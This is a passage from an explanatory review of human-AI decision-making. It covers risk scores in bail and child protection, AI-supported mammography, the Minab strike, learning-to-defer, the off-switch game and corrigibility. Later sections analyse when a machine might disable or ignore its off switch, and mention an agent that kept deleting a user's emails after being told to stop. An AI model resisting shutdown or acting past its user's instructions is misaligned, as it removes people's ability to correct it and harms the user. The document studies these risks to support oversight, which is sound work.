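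Grimon and Mills think the score let teams discuss what was new instead of spending the meeting piecing together a family's history. Notes from the meetings mention changes over time more often when the score was available, and may also mention the other children in the home and who had custody more often. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty.

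A high score also doesn't mean a visit will help. In the year before the trial's report, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them might add little. A lower-scoring child whose mother has just moved in with a violent partner could gain much more. The program predicted risk, and the team could consider what difference an investigation would make.

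This is good evidence of augmentation. The evidence of synergy is weaker, because the program did not decide alone for any group of children. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the program. The teams with the score still did better on child harm under most assumptions, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to automation, since a program built to decide alone would presumably take the new allegation into account.

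The results on race are encouraging but tentative, because the trial included only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. Some other findings have changed since earlier drafts. In one draft, the researchers reported that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-risk children, but they later traced this result to 544 children whose teams had never used the tool.

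*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more straightforward result from a newer trial. The trial randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. With the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or entered foster care, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, whereas they hardly changed in the Colorado trial. So a score can help either by directing attention to the highest-scoring children or by changing how people think about every child. Later reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits, though, because they depend on who is watching the family.

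### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI program rated each scan, and the rating determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but they still made the final decision on every scan.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women, 53,043 to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to ordinary double reading (The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The researchers had already reported that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with no increase in false alarms and 44% less reading work for radiologists (AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). A 44% cut from two readings per scan leaves just over one, so most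 scans in the AI group had a single reader.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has missed fewer dangerous ones. To test that, the trial had to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that count.

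| | AI decides on one or two readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | about 80% (calculated) | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues designed a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests only whether the new method is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. It wasn't, which is an important result for a method that nearly halves the reading. The trial can't establish that the method reduces interval cancers, although some summaries, such as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), describe a 12% reduction. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

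By these figures, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of about 75 or 80. If all of these extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as many, but they fell by 11. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, and others may have grown too slowly ever to do harm. But women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the two years after screening, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. This suggests that at least some of the earlier detection was useful. Only longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

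The trial compared two complete arrangements, so its results can't show how much of the benefit came from sending difficult scans to two readers and how much came from the program's help with detection. It also didn't test AI alone. Epocrates concludes that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading, but in the trial two radiologists still read the scans that the program rated most likely to show cancer.

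### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

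The only evidence here is journalism and official statements. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, but by July it had released nothing, and CNN reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). EconoTimes reported that the inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

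The pace of the campaign is fairly clear. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to consider the school, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before. But a great many targets still needed checking in a short time.

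Officials also seem to agree that the intelligence was out of date. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, based on officials involved in the unreleased review, which *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, not AI alone as the headline suggests.

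The software's role is disputed. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be true, because the program could have worked as intended and still recommended a school if its data still described the site as military. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly ran within the system at the time. In June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what part, if any, it had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

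David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but an officer may have made it only formally, like the radiologist who approves several hundred biopsy orders an hour.

This single case can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. Armies hit the wrong buildings because of old maps long before they had such software. Judging Maven requires knowing how many of the other targets were wrong, and how many mistakes human analysts would have made with the same data. Analysts working more slowly might have noticed the school, or the slower work might only have delayed the strike by a week.

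US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026)). The additional AI could help if it flags old images or compares them with independent sources, but it will confirm the same mistake if it checks a target against the same outdated records.

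### Why did the results differ?

The settings differ in how much time people had to decide, what they learned about the results of their decisions, what information they had that the software lacked, and what consequences they faced for disagreeing with it.

| Setting | Time per case | Feedback on outcomes | What the person knew that the software didn't | Cost of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
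| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Hearings under five minutes, with the decision usually made beforehand | Only for released defendants | Details of the charge, home address, notes on mental health | No formal barrier, but public blame if a released defendant offends |
| Child protection | Minutes; about a quarter of Colorado discussions took 15 or more | Mostly for investigated families | The new allegation | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores in Allegheny; none in Colorado |
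| Breast screening | One reading or two, as the program decides | Soon for detected cancers, up to two years for missed ones | Probably little, since both examine the same scan | Not reported |
| Minab | Unknown for this target | After the strike | Unknown | Unknown |

Extra information helped the social workers far more than it helped most of the judges. A report that a child has fresh bruises bears directly on whether to visit, and the score excluded it by design. Some of the judges' extra facts were useful and others weren't, and only a few judges could tell which were which. The broken-leg argument for keeping people in the decision therefore depends on which facts they have, and a court can't assume that its judges will pick out the useful ones without help.

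The Colorado teams also worked fast, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. But they discussed each case until everyone agreed, while each bail judge decided alone from a written report. Grimon and Mills found signs that the score reduced inequalities more in larger teams, although the county didn't assign team sizes at random.

Poor feedback probably hurts judges most. Judges never find out that someone they jailed was harmless, but they may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released. The weaker judges react to other people's crimes as one would expect of people who learn mainly from memorable failures. Radiologists get better feedback, but the MASAI researchers had to follow more than 100,000 women for two years to learn about missed cancers, and no radiologist could learn as much from her own cases.

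Recommendations can also change the consequences that decision-makers face for their choices. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One likely reason is that a judge who follows an algorithm's advice to release someone can put part of the blame on the recommendation if the release goes wrong.

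Public pressure can have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the judges made better decisions by overruling the algorithm less.

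The most important missing fact about Minab may turn out to be how hard it would have been to override the choice of target. Nobody has reported what an officer who doubted the target would have had to do to take it off the list, or how long that would have delayed the strike.

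## Who should decide which cases, and when should a machine defer?

Most of the bail judges who could overrule a risk score did so no better than chance, while Allegheny's call workers caught many of their program's mistakes. Both groups looked at every case. An organisation can instead send each case to a person or a machine, whichever is more likely to get it right. This requires a rule for handing cases over. A designer can set the rule in advance, a program can learn it from past decisions, or a machine can calculate each time whether asking a person is worthwhile.

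### Learning when to pass a case on

The simplest rule is for a program to hand a person the cases where its predictions are least certain. In *rejection learning*, the program incurs a fixed penalty for each case it hands over. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the program hands over every case where its estimated chance of being right is below 90%. This rule ignores how well the person will do with the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with a penalty for the person's own mistakes and called the result *learning to defer*. In the paper's hypothetical example, a program is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but it may still be the better choice for those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

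Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds:

| Kind of scan | Number | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 97% | 95% |
| Dense tissue | 200 | 80% | 75% |
| Scars from earlier surgery | 200 | 85% | 95% |

Alone, the program gets 912 scans right and the radiologist gets 910. If the program sends the radiologist the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest, which are the dense ones, the total falls to 902, fewer than either gets alone. If it sends the scarred ones instead, the total rises to 932.

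Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a program can learn such a rule while it learns to read the scans:

1. The hospital collects past scans, each with the radiologist's answer and the true diagnosis.
2. The program has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1.
3. On each scan, training raises the output for the true diagnosis. If the radiologist was right, training also raises the output for deferring.
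4. On a new scan, the program follows its highest output.

In symbols, training minimises the average of

−log *q*(truth) − *m* log *q*(defer),

where *q* is the program's output, and *m* is 1 if the radiologist was right and 0 if she was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution is also the most accurate rule, which is to defer whenever the radiologist is at least as likely to be right about such a scan as the program is. A hospital can add the cost of her time. If a reading costs as much as 0.05 of a mistake, the program should defer only when she is at least five percentage points more likely to be right.

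Training a program first and adding the rule for deferring later can work less well than training them together. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The program can only draw a straight line between yes and no. When it is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and separates yes from no properly in neither. Training it together with the rule for deferring lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one better.

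Their proof, however, covers only programs flexible enough to learn any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that these training methods have no equivalent guarantee for limited programs. Even if a simple program could divide the cases perfectly with the expert, training might not find that division. This gap is awkward because limited programs have the most to gain from this training.

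### What a learned rule needs

Training a model to defer requires records of both the person's decision and the correct answer for the same cases, and such records are scarce. Bail records, for example, don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Madras and colleagues found real decision data so hard to get that they simulated the human decision-makers in their experiments. They suggest pooling data from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. But if radiologists on average read scans with scarring well, a rule learned from their pooled data would send those scans even to a radiologist who reads them badly.

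The rule can also account for prejudice. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should decide more of that group's cases itself. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates between groups, and in their simulations this made the whole system fairer even when the decision-maker was strongly biased. The method works only if the records treated as correct answers aren't biased too, as arrest records can be.

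A basic rule of this kind also doesn't account for how many cases the staff can handle. On a day with 200 scarred scans and time for 80, the hospital would have to rank the scans by how much the radiologist is likely to add. Mozannar and Sontag also assume that future cases resemble the training cases, so a new scanner or a new radiologist can make the rule wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites recent methods for filling in missing human decisions, controlling each person's workload and coping with changing conditions.

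Deferral may also change how the radiologist reads scans. Her record comes from when she read every kind of scan, but now she sees only the hard ones. She may read more carefully because she knows the scans were hard for the program. She may also lose her sense of what an ordinary scan looks like, or start to expect cancer too often. In the luggage experiments, people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, so seeing mostly suspicious scans could lead her to raise more false alarms. The hospital could mix in some ordinary scans at random, which would also show whether the program still reads them better than she does.

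### Automating only the confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) criticise learning to defer for treating people's beliefs and effort as fixed. They propose instead measuring how people respond to the AI and then deciding what to automate.

To choose which cases to automate, a designer can show people the AI's probability *x* that the answer is yes, and record how often they are right at each value of *x*, which gives a curve, *V*(*x*). If the AI is calibrated and decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer automates the cases in which that probability is higher than *V*(*x*) and gives people the rest. For example, if the AI gives a probability of 95% and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide. People should decide when the AI's probability is 60% and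 they are right 70% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on online participants who judged whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, people gave its prediction too little weight and were less accurate than the AI alone. In a second experiment, the researchers tested five designs, and each scored within 1.6 percentage points of what the curve predicted. The best one automated the confident cases and showed people the AI's probability for the others. Hiding the probability made almost no difference, because an uncertain prediction adds little to what people already think. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than from giving people advice.

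Agarwal and Moehring reached a similar conclusion about radiologists in an earlier study with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists partly underweighted the AI's information and didn't account for how much it overlapped with their own. Unless someone could correct these mistakes, it would be best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

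The two studies give different reasons why people underuse the AI. The radiologists had too little confidence in it, while the fact-checkers trusted it about as much as they should but were overconfident in their own judgement. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, but the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they were wrong.

Under selective automation, nobody sees the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong, and average accuracy doesn't reveal them. The no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues also rules out any general guarantee for dividing cases this way unless the AI is completely certain. A hospital would therefore have to measure the curve for its own staff and program, and measure it again when either changed. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, the best design would still give people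 a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements. That design would be barely more accurate than automating everything.

### Showing options or facts instead of an answer

Some decisions need a person in every case, perhaps because someone has to be accountable for them or because the patient's own goals matter. In these cases, a program can narrow the options and leave the choice to the person. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies an exchange in which a person lists the answers she thinks possible and the AI returns a revised list.

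In the basic version, the user limits how often the AI may drop the right answer when the person had listed it, and how often it may fail to add the right answer when the person had missed it. The AI then keeps the list as short as it can within those limits. Suppose a doctor's list includes the true disease for 800 of 1,000 patients, and she sets the limits at 5% and 30%. On average, the AI would drop the true disease for at most 40 of the 800 patients and add it for at least 140 of the other 200, so the revised lists would include it for at least 900.

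To do this, the AI scores how badly each answer fits the case. It uses one cutoff for answers the person listed and another for answers she didn't. When the conversation has several rounds, the AI adjusts the cutoffs after each case, once the correct answer is known. This works even if the person changes her behaviour in response to the AI. Noorani and colleagues tested it with language models simulating a medical diagnosis and with online workers solving picture puzzles. The error rates stayed within the limits, and changing the limits shifted people's final accuracy in predictable ways.

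The guarantee covers only the list, though, so the doctor can still pick the wrong disease from it. The AI also has to receive the correct diagnosis soon after each case, which is difficult in cancer screening.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes a program that chooses which facts to show and leaves the judgement to a person. For example, a doctor with five minutes can't read a long file. A summary with the same items for every patient would probably omit an allergy that one patient in 100 has, because the entry is nearly always "no". A program that chooses facts for each patient can show the allergy only when the patient has it.

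For independent yes-or-no features, the best fixed summary shows those with the largest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of patients who have the feature. This value is 0.25 for a feature that half of patients have and 0.0099 for the allergy. The best tailored summary shows the features with the largest (*x* − *p*)², where *x* is 1 if this patient has the feature and 0 if not. For the patient with the allergy, this value is 0.98, so the allergy goes to the top.

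Readers can also learn from what a program leaves out. A doctor who knows that it reports blood pressure only when it is unusual can infer that an unreported pressure is normal. Guo and Spiess call readers who make such inferences sophisticated, and readers who ignore why information was selected naive. A summary designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and finding the best such summary can take an impractical amount of computation. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

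They simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten facts for each home cut the reader's error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It even did better than showing all 43 facts, because a true fact can mislead someone who draws the usual conclusion from it. A doctor might wrongly rule out heart disease, for example, on learning that the patient runs marathons.

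The readers in this test were simulated, so real doctors might draw different conclusions. A doctor can check each highlighted fact against the file, which is an advantage over a summary a language model writes in its own words. But she can't easily check whether the program has left out something important. Guo and Spiess also assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing. An insurer that wanted doctors to order fewer tests could mislead them by choosing which true facts to show.

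### Responsibility when the two disagree

Telling people who is responsible may also affect how they use advice. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to four groups that differed in what they read about how physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. After exclusions, each group had 24 physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then revise any answer that differed from the AI's.

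| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and developers equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect. Sharing responsibility equally made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Their accuracy was also lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The reminder at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the group with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

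Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their answers more often than the others, with no significant difference between the two groups. The reminder group must therefore have chosen better which answers to change, perhaps because the reminder prompted them to look at the case again. But 22 points is a surprisingly large gap between two groups that received advice from the same model. The study had few physicians and only ten cases, all taken from exam questions, so the result needs repeating. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might stop noticing the reminders after a while.

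### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing another approach, in which physicians check everything at first and less over time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, under an agreement that the industry's regulator must also sign.

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a pilot that lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can prescribe alone. After that, a random sample of about 10% goes to safety review.

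If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first stage's 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be 1.2%, because a program with that rate would get through 250 cases without a serious mistake about 5% of the time. That may be good enough for a drug that does little harm when renewed wrongly, but it would be a poor basis for handing over a drug that can kill. The figure also assumes that the physician notices every mistake.

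Doctors have resisted the plan. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state mainly argues that many people can't easily see a doctor. In explaining a similar 12-month pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that shortages of mental health providers leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. For someone who would otherwise run out of medicine, the AI should be compared with getting no prescription.

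### When should a machine ask?

In all of these designs, people decide in advance which cases they will see. An AI agent working through a long task will meet situations that nobody planned for, so it also needs a way to judge whether to stop and ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

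Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. With probability 0.6, deleting it is worth +10 to the user. Otherwise the folder contains something she needs, and deleting it is worth −20.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user allows a good deletion and blocks a bad one.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *U* be the value of the action to the user. Acting is worth the average of *U*, and stopping is worth 0. If the user judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise, so asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Asking adds information before the decision without any loss, so it is never worth less than acting or stopping, and it is worth more than both whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

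By the same reasoning, a robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to leave its off switch working, because it can treat being switched off as evidence that its action was bad. If the robot were certain of its goal, it would gain nothing from the switch, and would lose something if a person might press it by mistake.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose the user blocks a share *e* of the good deletions and allows a share *e* of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. The table shows the same calculation for agents with better grounds for confidence.

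| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Asking | Asking is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

In the first row, acting has a negative value, so asking the user is worthwhile if her decisions are better than stopping. In the last row, it is worthwhile only if she is right more than 98% of the time. Emanuel makes a version of this argument about doctors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch it off.

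A constant error rate may be too pessimistic about serious decisions, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a person who errs mostly when the choice makes little difference. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of asking over the better of acting and stopping is

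Δ = *σ*²*S* − |*μ*|*C*.

Here *S* is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the value of the action, averaged over the robot's belief. *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worth more when the robot is very unsure and the person's answers closely follow what is good for her, and less when the robot has strong grounds for its best guess and she often overrules it.

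The model also omits the burden of interrupting someone. At a probability of 0.9, asking a user who never errs gains only 2 over acting, so asking isn't worthwhile if the burden on her exceeds 2. Asking about every harmless step can also tire the user and make her worse at judging dangerous ones. If this approval fatigue raises her error rate *e* from 10% to 25%, the value of asking falls from 7.9 to 6.25, which is less than the 7 from acting.

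Designers can't solve this by making a machine uncertain about everything. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too little uncertainty made the robot hard to correct. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer to a person but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The original off-switch game models a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics. But the robot would still have to estimate them correctly.

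### When the machine misunderstands the person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that tries to infer from a person's orders what the person really wants. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes that it can correct. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

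That conclusion changes if the model is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models left out a feature the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, a cleaning robot that can't represent noise might treat its owner's order to use the slow, quiet setting at night as a mistake, because the fast setting cleans better. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, since it made the robots more obedient and they still did better than robots that always obeyed.

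Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer richer models and err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order (the first ten in their simulation) while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a check for one kind of error leaves the machine exposed to others. Carey's main example is a sign error. Suppose a programming mistake makes the agent count the loss of a needed file as +20 instead of −20. It values the deletion at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, and by its calculation, the user would be wrong to stop it in any outcome. If she might answer wrongly, asking can only reduce the expected value, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. The theorem about asking doesn't protect the user here, because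 it assumes that the machine assigns some probability to the true values.

In Carey's example, one machine in ten has such an error, and the harm is large enough that people lose on average whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown command that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machines ignore it. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the command, people can gain on average again. But the danger returns if the machine can avoid situations where the command works.

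Rewarding the machine for shutting down has problems too. If the reward is large, even a machine with the right values shuts down instead of doing anything useful. If the reward exactly matches the machine's expected gain from continuing, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the off switch will lead the machine to avoid it.

Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend on one small part of the system that engineers can verify, rather than on the machine's whole model of human values. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. Her order had gone to the same software that was deleting them. A separate control that cut off the agent's access to her mailbox would not have relied on the agent to obey, as long as the agent could not restore its own access.

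## What must people and machines share to understand each other?

Cutting off an agent's access to a mailbox works whether or not the agent has understood its user, but finer control depends on that understanding. A user who asks an agent to clean up her inbox may want it to archive old newsletters, while the agent treats this as permission to delete. Two colleagues would avoid this by sharing an understanding of the task, talking until they agreed, and having words for whatever they needed to discuss. Researchers have tried to make each of these possible between people and machines.

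### Checking that both mean the same thing

*Grounding in Communication* (1991), by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how people come to understand each other through *grounding*, the back-and-forth by which two parties establish that they mean the same thing. One person says something, and the other shows they have understood it, for example with a nod, a relevant reply or a repetition. They continue until the understanding is good enough for the purpose. A nod is enough in casual conversation, but a nurse who takes a drug dose over the telephone should read it back.

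Grounding takes more work in some media than in others. A person explaining something face to face can see a frown and start again, but someone typing to an AI has to notice her own confusion and put it into words. Language models also make verbal assurances less reliable as evidence of understanding. A colleague who replies that she will wait for approval has probably understood, but a program can produce the same sentence and then act without approval. A list of the 40 emails it proposes to delete is better evidence, because the user can compare the list with what she meant. Everett and colleagues based their diagnosis trial on grounding by having the AI summarise where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

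People also rely on conventions that nobody states. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only short hints about colour or number. Regular partners learn to infer more than a hint's literal content, for example that they should keep the card. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares actual play with the play that the hints' literal content would predict. The gap was large between two people, and between people and two AI programs that reason about a partner's intentions. It was near zero when AI programs played each other. The gap also varied when the same people played with different AI partners, so a convention that works with one program may fail with another.

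*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein and colleagues, sets out what joint work requires. The parties have to commit to working together, predict each other's actions well enough, and be able to redirect each other. They also have to maintain their common ground (the knowledge and assumptions they share) and repair it when it breaks down. A party that can no longer do its share should warn the others. The automatic controls Bainbridge described gave no such warning when they compensated for a fault until the operators could no longer fix it.

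### When a better program makes the team worse

To predict what a program will do, people need to know where it tends to fail. A radiologist might learn over a year that her program reads scans with scarring poorly, and check those scans more carefully. Psychologists call this kind of understanding a *mental model*. It goes out of date when the developer replaces the program, even with a better one.

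*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose program predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the old program's 50 mistakes all concerned younger people, whose files she checked herself, and that she corrected 40 and missed 10. The new program makes only 20 mistakes, but if all of them concern elderly patients, whose files she doesn't check, all 20 get through, twice as many as with the less accurate program.

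Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers in a box-sorting game. For each box, an AI called Marvin recommended a label. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing for that box. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting also earned nothing on average (80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0). Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

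The table shows what a player would earn on 100 boxes, 20 of them blue squares, before and after an update that makes Marvin 85% accurate. The 15 remaining errors are all on blue squares in the compatible update and all on other boxes in the incompatible one. These are illustrative extremes, worked out from the game's payments.

| Marvin | Player's picture | Accepts | Of which wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
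| Before the update | Correct | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | Out of date | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | Correct | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | Out of date | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Incompatible update | Correct | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

A player who takes 100 boxes to notice the incompatible update loses $3.00. If she then earns an extra 20 cents per 100 boxes, she needs another 1,500 boxes to recover the loss.

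In the experiment, players saw 150 boxes, and the update came halfway through. Players who got a compatible update did better than those whose Marvin never changed, while players who got an incompatible one did worse because they had to learn its errors again. Marvin's errors were easy to learn because they followed a simple rule and players saw the result of each choice immediately. A doctor may wait a month to find out whether a patient came back, so she would probably take much longer to notice that she had misunderstood an algorithm's errors.

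Ordinary training doesn't prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old program got right that the new one also gets right. They simulated six updates to programs that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans. Every update improved the program's overall performance, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. They had trained the old versions on just 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, so updates to a mature product may be less disruptive.

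Developers can reduce the problem by training the new program to minimise

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old program got right, and *λ* is the extra weight on those cases. In the simulations, a moderate *λ* made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could cost a good deal. A developer could also tell users which cases have become less reliable.

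None of this gives a patient her own mental model of the program, because she may encounter it only once. She depends on the hospital to know where the program fails and to tell her if her case is one where it does.

### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

Even a doctor who knows a program well will sometimes disagree with it about a patient. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that under ideal conditions such a disagreement can't last. Suppose two people reason perfectly and start with the same beliefs, but then see different evidence. If each knows what probability the other assigns to an event, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

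In this example, 100 patients have the same complaint. The doctor has only the result of her physical examination, and the program has only the blood test result. Both have the figures in this table.

| Examination | Blood test | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Abnormal | 20 | 18 |
| Suspicious | Normal | 20 | 6 |
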